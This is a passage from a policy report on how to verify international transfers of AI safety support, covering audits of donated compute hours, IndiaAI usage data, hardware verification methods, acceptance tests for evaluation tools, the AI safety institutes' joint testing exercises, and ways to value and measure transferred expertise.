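| 86,400 unused hours | Staff or project approvals came late | Compare the opening date with the approvals and the first job |
| | The cluster was down | Compare the operator's outage record with the centre's requests for help |
| | The centre works in bursts | Plot use by week against its testing schedule |
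| | The centre asked for too much, or the provider offered it | Read the original request |
| | The centre never had all 100 chips | Find the largest number in use at one time, then try to start 100 |
| 11,600 unexplained hours | Staff tested the system before they registered projects | Compare job dates with registration dates |
| | Users mistyped or left out the project code | Look at the same user's neighbouring jobs |
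| | The operator's own maintenance appears in the log | Ask which accounts the operator uses |
| | Someone ran private or commercial work | Interview the user and examine the output |
| | An outsider used a stolen password, or the centre sold access | Check login locations, then payments |
| | Someone added false entries | Compare them with power readings for the same hours |

Some of the innocent explanations come from how clusters work. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* says that a research group gets no extra time to make up for a week of maintenance, and that it is less likely to reach its target if it works in bursts than if it spreads its jobs evenly. A testing centre may have little choice but to work in bursts, since its busiest weeks come when a developer gives it a new model.

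Suppose the dates show that 7,000 of the unexplained hours were early tests, and failed jobs that restarted without a project code account for another 2,500. The remaining 2,100 hours, 1.6 per cent of the log, belong to one account that ran only at night. That is few enough for the reviewer to ask the account's owner about each job. If the owner has no good answer, the reviewer would publish 127,500 hours as accounted for and 2,100 as unexplained.

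A matching project code doesn't prove that a job was a safety test, so the reviewer should also draw a random sample from the 118,000 matched hours. Sampling hours is better than sampling jobs, because one large job can use more compute than a thousand small ones. For each hour, the reviewer finds the job that was running and asks the centre for its settings and results. If a tenth of the hours went to something else, the chance of missing this in *n* draws is 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 29 draws. If only 1 per cent of the hours went to something else, the reviewer would need 299 draws for the same confidence. These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise a wrong job from its output, which takes some knowledge of AI evaluation.

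### Low use in compute access programmes

The 60 per cent in the example would be ordinary in practice. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing for startups, researchers and public bodies, has produced some of the most detailed figures. Its subsidies are domestic, but they leave the same kinds of records as international transfers. The government gives users a discount on machines that private companies own, instead of buying the chips itself, according to The Indian Express article *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*.

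In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the programme had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026). The blog veda.ng relays much lower figures for use, which The Economic Times had reported from a letter IndiaAI sent to its suppliers. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were using 7,418. That is 22 per cent of the committed GPUs and 59 per cent of the assigned ones. The 59 per cent is the fair comparison for the testing centre, because the centre had already received its allocation.

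Other reports leave the number of GPUs in use uncertain. *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (telecomlive, 2026) reports that only a fifth were in use, but this figure may come from the same letter, so it cannot count as a second source. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the number in use at 15,114 out of about 40,000, twice as many as in the letter. That is 38 per cent, the same share that the letter gives for assigned chips, so Takshashila may have included chips assigned to users who had not yet started using them.

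Official totals in hours are even harder to interpret. In August a minister reported that the government had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs together could supply that in about ten days. The developer Sarvam AI apparently got more than that on its own, with 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million hours, according to press reports cited by veda.ng. The reported bill was ₹2.467 billion, or ₹138 an hour, close to the roughly ₹140 an hour that suppliers had bid for an H100, so the reported quantity and price are consistent. The minister's total probably leaves out such large grants for model developers.

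This kind of comparison takes little work and needs no access to any machine. It would be unnecessary if IndiaAI published usage figures. *Number of Our Users*, IndiaAI's public register, has columns for the applicant, the number and type of GPUs, the supplier, the subsidy and the date by which work must start, but none for hours used.

Commentators mostly blame the process for the low use. According to telecomlive, suppliers were slow to deploy the chips, IndiaAI was slow to allocate them, and companies lacked money. Companies could plausibly lack money even though the compute is subsidised, because the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, that it covers at most 40 per cent of the cost. Takshashila also points to the approval process. Requests under 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days, receive automatic approval each month, but a committee reviews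 anything larger. Researchers must have a record of cited publications to be eligible.

Low use is therefore weak evidence of low demand. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the founders of three startups chosen by the government to build language models said a shortage of GPUs was still a major bottleneck. By October 2026, however, a senior official was complaining of "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A verifier can separate the explanations by recording the dates when each project applied, received approval and ran its first job.

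Spending has so far been a useful second source. Business Standard (2026) reported in March that a parliamentary committee had found the programme had spent about ₹2.57 billion of the ₹8 billion earmarked for the year, which is consistent with chips sitting idle. Spending will soon be less informative, because the government will have bought GPU time whether or not anyone uses it. In the latest bidding round, it plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs, or 438 million GPU-hours, and hand it out as people apply.

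A different difficulty with the American pilot is working out how much compute was available to use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Most of the machines were not available all year, and many were already near capacity with other research. Multiplying 5,000 chips by the 8,760 hours in a year would therefore overstate the compute the programme could provide and understate the share of available compute that was used.

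### Methods from research on AI agreements

The checks described so far rely on records that people could falsify. Researchers who study how states might verify limits on AI have looked for evidence that is harder to fake. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Someone checking a gift of compute needs most of the checks on declared uses but can usually ignore hidden data centres.

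Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods in their study need years of research first. The table shows how developed each method is and what evidence it could add about a compute grant.

| Method | What it could show about a grant | Readiness in late 2026 |
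|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | The hardware arrived and is still there | Usable now, with access |
| Remote location reports from chips | Shipped chips have stayed in the region | Needs chips that protect their secret keys better |
| Signed hardware reports | Named software ran on a genuine chip | Available in recent chips, but not proven against a determined state |
| Signed records of training jobs | A particular job produced a particular model | Proof of concept |
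| Power or current measurements | The chips did the declared type of work | Research, including tests on a single chip |
| Recording all data entering and leaving a cluster | Later checks can compare jobs with what the cluster received and sent | Research |
| Running part of a job again | The job produces the claimed result | Usable where the recipient will share the job; rivals need a cluster they both trust |

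A remote location report uses the time a signal takes to travel. Servers in known places send a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. This could show that a chip meant for Kenya had not gone to Europe, but it could not rule out Uganda. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in the chip's place.

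A signed hardware report can show what a chip was running. The chip calculates a short code from the software loaded on it, and any change to the software would change the code. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the chip then signs the code with a key stored in the hardware, which ties the software to a particular machine. A testing centre could use such a report to show that it ran an agreed evaluation program, and would not have to hand over the questions or answers. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the technique is fast, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Having to trust the manufacturer is a serious problem for rival states, but a small one for a donor and a recipient who already depend on Nvidia.

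Scale is a bigger obstacle for signed reports on AI workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes these reports as still needing research, and finds that the protected mode on current GPUs does not support jobs that run across several chips. If that is right, the centre could not obtain a signed report for tests of a model with 100 billion parameters, which needs at least three H100s. For training jobs, *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a trial system that creates a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model, which an outsider can later check for alterations.

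Confirming the type of work without seeing its content is harder. Training a model and answering users' questions load a chip differently, which can affect how much electricity it draws. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by its power draw would probably be difficult if a state were trying to disguise it, but possibly feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues this research with measurements on an Nvidia H200. For a grant, power readings can already be used more simply, to show whether a chip reserved for a job is busy or idle.

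*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster. The recordings provide raw evidence of what the machines did, but someone still has to decide whether the work was allowed. The method does not cover hidden compute.

Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" is the most useful idea for a grant. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets inspectors verify part of it, and shows that the unverified hours are too few for a violation. The same reasoning limits what the 11,600 unexplained hours could have been used for. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, they amount to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 5 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That is too little to train a large modern language model from scratch, but enough to adapt an existing one for a purpose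 that the grant excluded.

### Why co-operative parties need less, and when they need more

Baker and colleagues designed their framework for thousands of chips running for months in states determined to hide violations. They expect such states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make much more progress. Checking a donation of 100 chips for 90 days is easier, because the reviewer can ask a willing recipient for another record whenever two figures don't match.

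The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly counts the amount, allocation and location of compute among what people can verify today or soon. Without co-operation and trust, as between geopolitical rivals, the hardware would also have to detect tampering, and several countries would have to audit it for hidden weaknesses. Estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

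Co-operation between the provider and the recipient is not enough when both gain from the same false claim. A company that has promised 216,000 hours and a centre that wants its grant renewed both have a reason to report full use. If both sign the same inflated log, the second signature adds no evidence. The reviewer then needs a source with nothing to gain from the inflated total, such as the electricity company or the evaluators who ran the jobs. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower protection relatively simple and ready to use, though the success of these measures depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. In a centre with ten evaluators, a reviewer can ask each of them separately which weeks they used the chips and for what.

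It also fails when the recipient has something to hide, such as chips it has resold or lent to the army. This risk is greatest with shipped hardware, because the recipient controls both the machines and the log. With cloud credits, the provider can see unusual use and close the account. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, so a diverted gift could put the provider in breach of its own government's rules. For a large shipment of such chips, repeated inspections from the start are worth the cost.

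### What the recipient can keep private

A safety institute has good reasons not to show its logs to everyone. Job names can reveal which company's unreleased model it is testing, and a sudden rise in compute use can reveal when the testing is happening. Test questions lose their value if developers see them in advance, and results may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. The problem is most serious when the compute provider also develops models, because it could learn how the institute plans to test the provider's own products.

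Governments may object to being inspected at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty concerns. Those may matter most to a recipient country, especially if the inspectors come from the donor's country.

For each job, a reviewer needs only the number and type of chips, the start and end times, and a project code to reconcile the grant, which is less than the recipient may fear. The code can be a random number, and a reviewer whom both sides accept can hold the list of project names. The public needs only monthly totals. The American pilot and IndiaAI publish the names of the people or organisations that receive compute. This works for most research, but a safety institute could withhold the names of its projects until it has published the tests.

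For the sampled jobs, the reviewer can read the settings and results at the institute and take away only a note of whether each job matched its project. The institute can also make later changes to the log detectable without revealing its contents. At the end of each month, it calculates a short code from the complete log and gives the code to the reviewer. If anyone then alters an entry, the log will no longer match the code. The institute therefore cannot rewrite the log without being detected once it knows which jobs the reviewer has drawn, although the original entries could still be false.

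Confidential computing could eventually replace some of these visits. The UN board describes an arrangement in which both sides approve a program, each supplies private data, and neither learns anything except the result. It adds that some states could probably break the protection.

If an institute still refuses to let anyone sample its jobs, the verifier shouldn't conclude that it misused the compute. In the example, the record would list 129,600 hours as used, according to the scheduler log, and 118,000 of those as matched to registered projects. It would list the purpose of the work as reported by the recipient but not confirmed.

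## Checking transfers of safety tools and model access

A donated chip can serve only a limited number of users at once, so a log can show how many hours each user received. But a provider can copy evaluation software for almost nothing, keep it after sharing it, and make it available to every country at once by publishing it. A verifier therefore learns little from what the provider sent and has to find out what the recipient can do with the software.

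### Why development cost and downloads mislead

When many people use the same tool, as with an open-source release, crediting each user with its full development cost would count that cost many times over. Dividing the cost among the users works no better. If a safety institute spends $2 million on a program and 50 foreign centres install it, each centre's share is $40,000. If another 50 install it, each share falls to $20,000, although every copy works as well as before. Development cost measures the provider's effort, much of which the provider would have made for its own purposes anyway.

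Download counts can overstate or understate how much a tool is used. Programmers often set machines to reinstall software every night, so a centre that never runs a test could account for 365 downloads a year. Another centre might download the program once and share it with 20 evaluators.

### Four kinds of tools and access

**Published evaluation software.** The UK's AI Security Institute created Inspect, and Singapore's institute runs its tests on Project Moonshot. Both are open-source tools that automate the steps of a model evaluation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which the UK ran cybersecurity tests in Inspect and other members used the same tool to read the logs. Reviewing the results took less time than in an earlier exercise without a common format.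 A published account like this is better evidence of use than a download count because it identifies the users and what they did.

**Restricted test sets.** Owners keep some test questions private so developers cannot train models on them, or because the questions themselves are dangerous. For the same exercise, France contributed an internal cybersecurity test set of 13,000 prompts, and the UK ran each prompt ten times.

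**Model access beyond public use.** A developer may let an institute test a model before its release or examine its internal workings. Anthropic gave the UK institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The UK's access to newer models was in doubt for part of 2026.

**Incident and vulnerability information.** In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of serious AI security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The registry is only a proposal. A small transfer of vulnerability information has probably already happened inside the network. In its February 2025 exercise, two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some categories of safety test in Kiswahili. The published results call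 them Model A and Model B, but Japan's institute mentions that annotators could see which model was which, so only members could learn which one was weaker. For a warning like this, a verifier should record when the recipient got it and when it became public, because a warning that arrives after publication gives the recipient nothing extra.

### An acceptance test

Software can be tested the way engineers commonly test a new machine, on the customer's premises before the customer signs for it. The provider hands over a named version of the tool, a set of tasks, the settings, and the logs and scores from its own runs. The test should use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so both sides can keep an identical copy. Before the test starts, they agree how close the recipient's score has to be to the provider's.

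The recipient first installs the tool on machines it controls, then runs the reference evaluation and compares its score with the provider's. Finally, it adapts the evaluation to a local language or use.

The margin depends on how much scores vary from run to run. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give figures for Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles. With one style of instructions, an open-weight model solved 62.0 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between attempts. If provider and recipient each average ten runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of:

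4.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.0 points

About 95 per cent of faithful repeats would then fall within four points of the provider's score. If the recipient runs the test only once, the calculation gives 4.5 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 4.7 points, and the margin widens to about nine. A score of 54 per cent would pass with one run but fail with ten, so the extra runs are worth the compute.

Scores can match despite a fault. When the institutes removed the model's tool for running Python programs, its success rate did not change significantly, because it found other ways to run them, but it used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode. The recipient should therefore compare token use as well as scores. Other faults do lower the score. For example, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the same model's average score by 39 per cent.

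The provider's material may also contain mistakes. One Intercode task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A recipient that finds such an error has shown more understanding than one that only reproduces the score. However, the recipient should run the uncorrected version first, because correcting the error would change the result.

Adapting a safety test to another language takes more than translation. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks that mentioned the phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, Singapore's institute replaced them with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would know. Names in a task must also match those in the software it calls, or the task won't work and a model can appear safe just because it couldn't complete it. Poor language skills may have a similar effect. Canada's institute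 found that models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that they were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. An adapted test should therefore include harmless tasks that a working model can complete, and native speakers should check a sample of the scores.

| Step | What a pass shows | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Install | The recipient has a working copy on its own machines | A missing licence or component, unsuitable hardware, or no one free to do the work |
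| Run the reference evaluation | It can also obtain the model, tasks and compute | An expired account, too few chips, or a tool that works only on the provider's platform |
| Reproduce the score | Its software, model and settings probably match the provider's | A wrong version or setting, a blocked internet connection, or an error in the provider's result |
| Adapt | Its staff understand the tool well enough to change it | Inconsistent translation, unreliable automatic scoring, too few native speakers, or a licence that forbids changes |

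If the recipient cannot complete the first two steps, the verifier should record the tool as sent but not delivered. A centre that passes the first three steps but fails the fourth has a working tool, but can use it only to answer the provider's questions. The log should also show who did the work. If the provider's engineers did most of it, the test shows that the tool works at the centre, but a separate test is needed to show what the centre's staff can do alone.

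Institutions can be left out of AI evaluation even when it requires little hardware. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish-led evaluation of AI for fetal ultrasound that used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The paper attributes the African sites' lack of a role in the analysis to gaps in expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, which more chips would not have filled.

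### The joint testing exercises

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science share tools and test models together. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three exercises. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, and larger exercises followed in February and July 2025. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise as of November 2026.

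The February exercise tested how models answer questions in different languages. The July exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a file reader to carry out tasks. Both exercises also had a cybersecurity part.

| Exercise | Tasks | Languages | Models | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, safeguards | Requests involving crime, privacy and intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards | Ten | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
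| February 2025, cybersecurity | Cybench (40 hacking tasks) and the French test set | English and Korean for the UK's Cybench runs | Mistral Large | UK |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | 156 tasks per language | Nine | Two unnamed models | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Cybench and Intercode | No language comparison | Two unnamed open-weight models | UK, EU and Australia |

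In a February test of two models, human annotators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. In July, agents handled an average of only about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks safely, but that exercise used different models and tasks, so the lower figures do not measure a decline.

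The results on automatic scoring matter more for anyone sharing tools. In both exercises a "judge" model scored the answers and people checked its scores. In July one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A centre that received this scoring system and relied on it for Kiswahili would get many wrong results, even if the software ran perfectly.

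### How far the institutes' results agreed

The exercises provide less evidence on this than their design allows. In February, Singapore repeated some tests and the institutes judged the repeated runs "sufficiently consistent", but Vij and colleagues give no margin for that judgement. In July, three institutes ran the cybersecurity tests from a common starting point. The main results are broken down by model, test set and setting, but not by institute, so readers cannot see how closely the three agreed.

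Canada's section of the July report gives one model's rate of safe behaviour in English as 57.1 per cent, while France's gives it as 60 per cent, a difference of four or five tasks out of 156. Neither section includes an explanation. The cybersecurity results also show that higher temperatures harmed Model E's performance, but the summary at the end lists the decline under Model F. Someone choosing settings from the summary alone would adjust the wrong model. Neither discrepancy is serious, but both are reasons to give recipients the logs along with the report.

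People also scored similar answers differently. In February, a French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought theirs gave usable instructions. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote.

### What the exercises reveal about members' ability

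Adan and colleagues coded each member's documented role in all three exercises. Eight of the ten members ran models at least once. Some of this work went well beyond following instructions. France rewrote the judge's instructions and ran the full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself. Korea tried 11 temperature settings, running each five times. Both institutes would probably pass most of the acceptance test.

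The other two members, Kenya and Canada, have no documented runs. In February, Kenya annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July its staff were writing new tasks and software for them. The last step of the acceptance test requires this kind of work, but there is no record that Kenya completed the earlier steps. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. Adan and colleagues see this as a gap in control, because Kenya contributed to the evaluation but had no documented way to repeat it.

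They may be right about the arrangement, but the exercises are weak evidence that Kenya lacks the ability. Canada, a wealthy country, has a similar record, and either institute may have chosen to specialise in languages. The published reports may also omit some of the participants' work. The members designed the exercises to improve testing methods, and dividing the work was an efficient way to do that. To measure ability as well, the network could ask every member to run the same small reference test and publish the scores side by side.

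### Access that ends and versions that age

The UK institute had led part of each of the three exercises before it lost access to some new American models. According to Rozen's summary of a Telegraph report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the institute before release, but has since reversed the request. While the request stood, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The institute could not test models without access to them, even though its staff and computers were as good as before.

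A written agreement may offer little protection. Jackson noted that the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in 2024 were not legally binding. An agreement on those terms with a foreign institute would count as a pledge rather than a commitment until the institute's account opened. After that, the verifier should count the days access worked. If a developer promises 90 days and suspends the account for 20, it has delivered 70. The record should also state whether the institute could only send the model questions or could also examine its internal workings, and whether it was free to publish.

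Who provides the access can matter as much as how long it lasts. Masakhane, an African research community, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI, so OpenAI helped pay for a test of its own models. The next round of testing may depend on OpenAI's goodwill, although the funding doesn't make these results wrong.

Tools and models also go out of date. A developer can change a model on its own servers without changing its name, so an institute should send the same few questions each week and look for a shift in the answers. The institute can keep the original file of an open-weight model. Testing Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which date from 2024, reveals little about current models, but they would still suit an acceptance test, which only needs a known result. A pass should be recorded with a date and version number, and the recipient should repeat the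 test after any major update.

A provider's government may forbid it to send some test material abroad, such as questions about weapons or working attacks on computer systems. The provider can still report how many test sets it shared and how many it withheld, with a general reason for withholding each one. If it shares six of ten, the record should show six shared. The provider could also run a withheld test on a model the recipient chooses and send back the score. The score is useful, but providing it is a service that leaves the recipient unable to run the test itself.

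If the provider shares a restricted test set, the two sides can show a reviewer that they hold the same questions by comparing short codes calculated from their copies of the file. Matching codes do not show that the questions are good, so at least one reviewer whom both sides trust should read a sample.

### Whether published tools should count as assistance

Publishing software is not in itself assistance to anyone in particular. The developer built it for its own work and would have released it whether or not a given country needed help. The register therefore lists the release as a public good without crediting any country.

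It is better to count the help that comes with a published tool than to give no credit for anything connected with it. If nothing counted, a provider that wanted recognition could keep its software private and hand out copies one at a time, which would be worse for everyone else. If engineers spend 12 working days getting Inspect to run at a foreign centre, that help has a recipient, a date and a cost. So does a translated test set or a promise to fix faults for two years.

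This help needs checking too, because a provider could claim to have helped everyone who watched an online talk. The acceptance test limits such claims. Support counts as delivered when the provider has done the work, and as used when the centre completes a step it could not complete before.

The verifier also has to credit whoever adapted a tool. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks for the July exercise, and members who might otherwise be listed only as recipients did much of that work. Kenya's ten fraud tasks were used in the tests in all nine languages. A register of transfers would list Kenya as the provider of those tasks and Singapore, which ran them and adapted them into Hindi, as one of the recipients.

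## Measuring expertise and whether it stayed with the recipient

A testing centre may pass an acceptance test for a new tool while the provider's engineer is on site, then fail the same test a year later. To record a transfer of expertise as effective, a verifier has to find out what the centre's own staff can do after the provider's experts leave. Providers usually report things that are easier to measure, such as what the experts cost, how long they stayed and how many people they taught.

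### Why skill is hard to measure

Much skill is never written down. An experienced evaluator may suspect that a model looks safe only because the test software has failed, but be unable to explain why. A list of course topics doesn't cover such knowledge, so a verifier has to watch people work.

Salaries differ between countries, so a value in dollars makes an engineer from Nairobi look less helpful than an equally good teacher from Berlin.

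Hours of training do not measure what anyone learned. If one official already knows most of a 40-hour course and another cannot follow it, both attendance records will still show 40 hours.

Trained people leave, partly because training makes them more attractive to other employers. If a centre's two best evaluators join an AI company abroad, their skill still exists but the recipient has lost it. The UN suggests running coding boot camps at local universities, with incentives for graduates to stay in the country.

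Several helpers can claim the same result. FAIR Forward, an initiative that the German Agency for International Cooperation (GIZ) ran in seven African and Asian countries from 2019 to 2026, helped Ghana's communications ministry draft a national AI strategy. Dubey, Salvi and colleagues write in *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) that this work also drew in other partners, including Britain's foreign ministry, and so strengthened the review and adoption of the strategy. Germany and Britain could each report the strategy as a result of their help, although Ghana's ministry has the best claim to it.

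### What an expert's time costs

TOSSD is a statistical framework for official support that covers more than aid. *TOSSD methodology on South-South Co-operation* (TOSSD Task Force Secretariat, 2020) gives a formula for valuing the work of officials whom one government lends to another. The provider reports the officials' salary cost for the time they spent in the recipient country and on preparation and follow-up. TOSSD's staff convert this sum at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that adjusts for differences in price levels. The provider reports flights, accommodation, daily allowances and similar expenses separately, and the PPP rate does not apply to them.

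Value = (salary cost in local currency ÷ PPP rate) + other expenses

Suppose a government lends an AI evaluator to a foreign testing centre for three months and pays a salary of 100,000 units of its own currency a month (all figures are invented). The salary totals 300,000 units, which is $6,000 at a market exchange rate of 50 units to the dollar. At a purchasing power parity (PPP) rate of 20, meaning that 20 units buy at home what one dollar buys in the United States, it is $15,000. Travel adds $8,000, so the total is $14,000 at the market rate and $23,000 at PPP.

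The $23,000 figure adds dollars of purchasing power to dollars of actual spending, so it is useful for comparing providers, but an auditor would not find a payment of that amount in the accounts. The TOSSD Task Force's *The quantification of in-kind technical co-operation in TOSSD* (2018) justifies the conversion as a measure of opportunity cost, because the official's regular work at home goes undone. If the government instead hires an expert on the international market, it reports the contract price without conversion.

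The formula fits visiting experts better than remote ones. It counts time in the recipient country, plus preparation and follow-up, so it leaves out time spent teaching by video from abroad. A government that reports online help should therefore state the days spent on it separately.

There are three main alternatives. A provider can report the real cost at the market exchange rate, or it can report a standard salary for each job, regardless of who does it. The third method, which Costa Rica uses, is to report the real cost plus a supplement for accumulated knowledge, which depends on whether the expert has more or less than ten years of experience. The table shows the result of each method for the evaluator in the example and for an equally experienced colleague from a country with American prices, who earns $8,000 a month. It uses invented figures for the standard salary ($6,000 a month)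 and the supplement (20 per cent of salary).

| Method | Evaluator with the lower salary | Evaluator with the higher salary | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cost | $14,000 | $32,000 | High salaries |
| PPP | $23,000 | $32,000 | Time, with a partial correction for low pay |
| Standard salary table | $26,000 | $26,000 | Time alone, unless the table has grades |
| Real cost with experience supplement | $15,200 | $36,800 | High salaries and long careers |

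None of the developing countries that the TOSSD Task Force consulted as providers of support used a standard salary table, which is one reason the Task Force proposed using purchasing power parity (PPP). Its 2018 paper reports that Chile used real cost, but its 2020 paper reports that Chile used PPP. A verifier should therefore ask a provider for its actual calculation.

All four methods also assign a higher value to slower work. An adviser who takes six months to teach what a colleague teaches in three will count for about twice as much salary. PPP is a reasonable default for comparing what governments gave up, provided the record also includes the number of days and the expert's qualifications. A verifier needs different evidence to measure how much the recipient benefited.

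### Counts that rise while ability does not

Dubey and colleagues report that FAIR Forward trained more than 256,000 professionals, of whom 254,127 were learners on 53 online courses. They write that these learners "benefited", which could include people who opened a course and never finished it. One of the initiative's own targets was stricter: 16,000 participants successfully completing a course. An undated GIZ page, *Fair ground rules for artificial intelligence*, gives a total of more than 100,000 learners. Neither total measures how many people can now do something they couldn't do before.

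Documents are also hard to count. Dubey and colleagues list three national AI strategies that FAIR Forward supported, but elsewhere they count five national strategies and frameworks. They also estimate that better government frameworks benefit over 165 million people in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, roughly the entire population of those countries.

Suppose a donor doubles its help to a testing centre from one year to the next (again with invented figures). Advisers' working days rise from 60 to 120, trainees from 20 to 60, and published guidelines from two to six, while the number of staff who can run an evaluation alone falls from three to two. This can happen even if everyone reports honestly. In this example, most of the extra trainees came from other ministries and went back to them. The advisers wrote the guidelines and ran the evaluations themselves, so nobody on the staff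 had enough practice to replace an evaluator who left.

Attendance lists and counts of working days can still show that a provider delivered a course, which is the third of the five stages, but they show little about the later stages. GIZ's staff seem to know this, because FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026) includes the heading "Capacity building is not about more seats, it's about better fits".

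### Asking graduates

Many programmes also ask participants whether the training helped. One of FAIR Forward's targets was for 3,000 of 5,000 people to confirm that the training had helped them make better use of open AI resources. These answers are cheap to collect, and graduates know things about their own work that no examiner can observe. But people may overstate the benefit out of politeness to an organisation that gave them a free course, and some who learned little will not reply.

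The initiative's most detailed survey covers its boot camps for women and minoritised groups in South Africa, Ghana and Rwanda, which taught programming, statistics and machine learning over several months. Olaya, Govender and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Data Science Bootcamp for Women and Minoritised Groups*, received answers from 62 of the 95 graduates, of whom 83 per cent were using the skills in their current position. The share among all graduates could be anywhere from 54 per cent, if none of the other 33 were using the skills, to 89 per cent, if all of them were.

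Later accounts can also repeat a percentage with the wrong denominator. BMZ Digital's *New skill unlocked*, on the German development ministry's website, describes the same survey as covering 65 per cent of "180 graduates". That would be 117 people, almost twice as many as answered. The boot camps eventually had 180 places, after Uganda joined, which may explain the mistake.

Tracer studies, which follow graduates through their careers, can show whether people stayed in the field. IDOS (2026), a German development research institute, surveyed graduates of its postgraduate programme from 1965 to 2023. It reached around 800 of them, and 366 replied. People who have changed jobs and countries are often the hardest to reach, so a tracer study can easily miss the departures a verifier wants to count. For a testing centre with a dozen trainees, comparing the course list with the payroll is better.

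### Examinations and blind samples

Testing people before and after a course measures learning more directly. If both tests use the same questions, some of the improvement will come from remembering them. The usual remedy is to write two versions of equal difficulty, give half the group version A and the other half version B, and then swap them for the second test. A test on the last day also favours short-term memory, so the examiner should return months later with a third version.

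Medical laboratories use a method that tests the whole institution. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories without telling them what the samples contain, and compares their results with the known answer. The WHO has run one for influenza since 2007. Organisers often express a laboratory's result as a z-score:

*z* = (laboratory's result − correct result) ÷ permitted standard deviation

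By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

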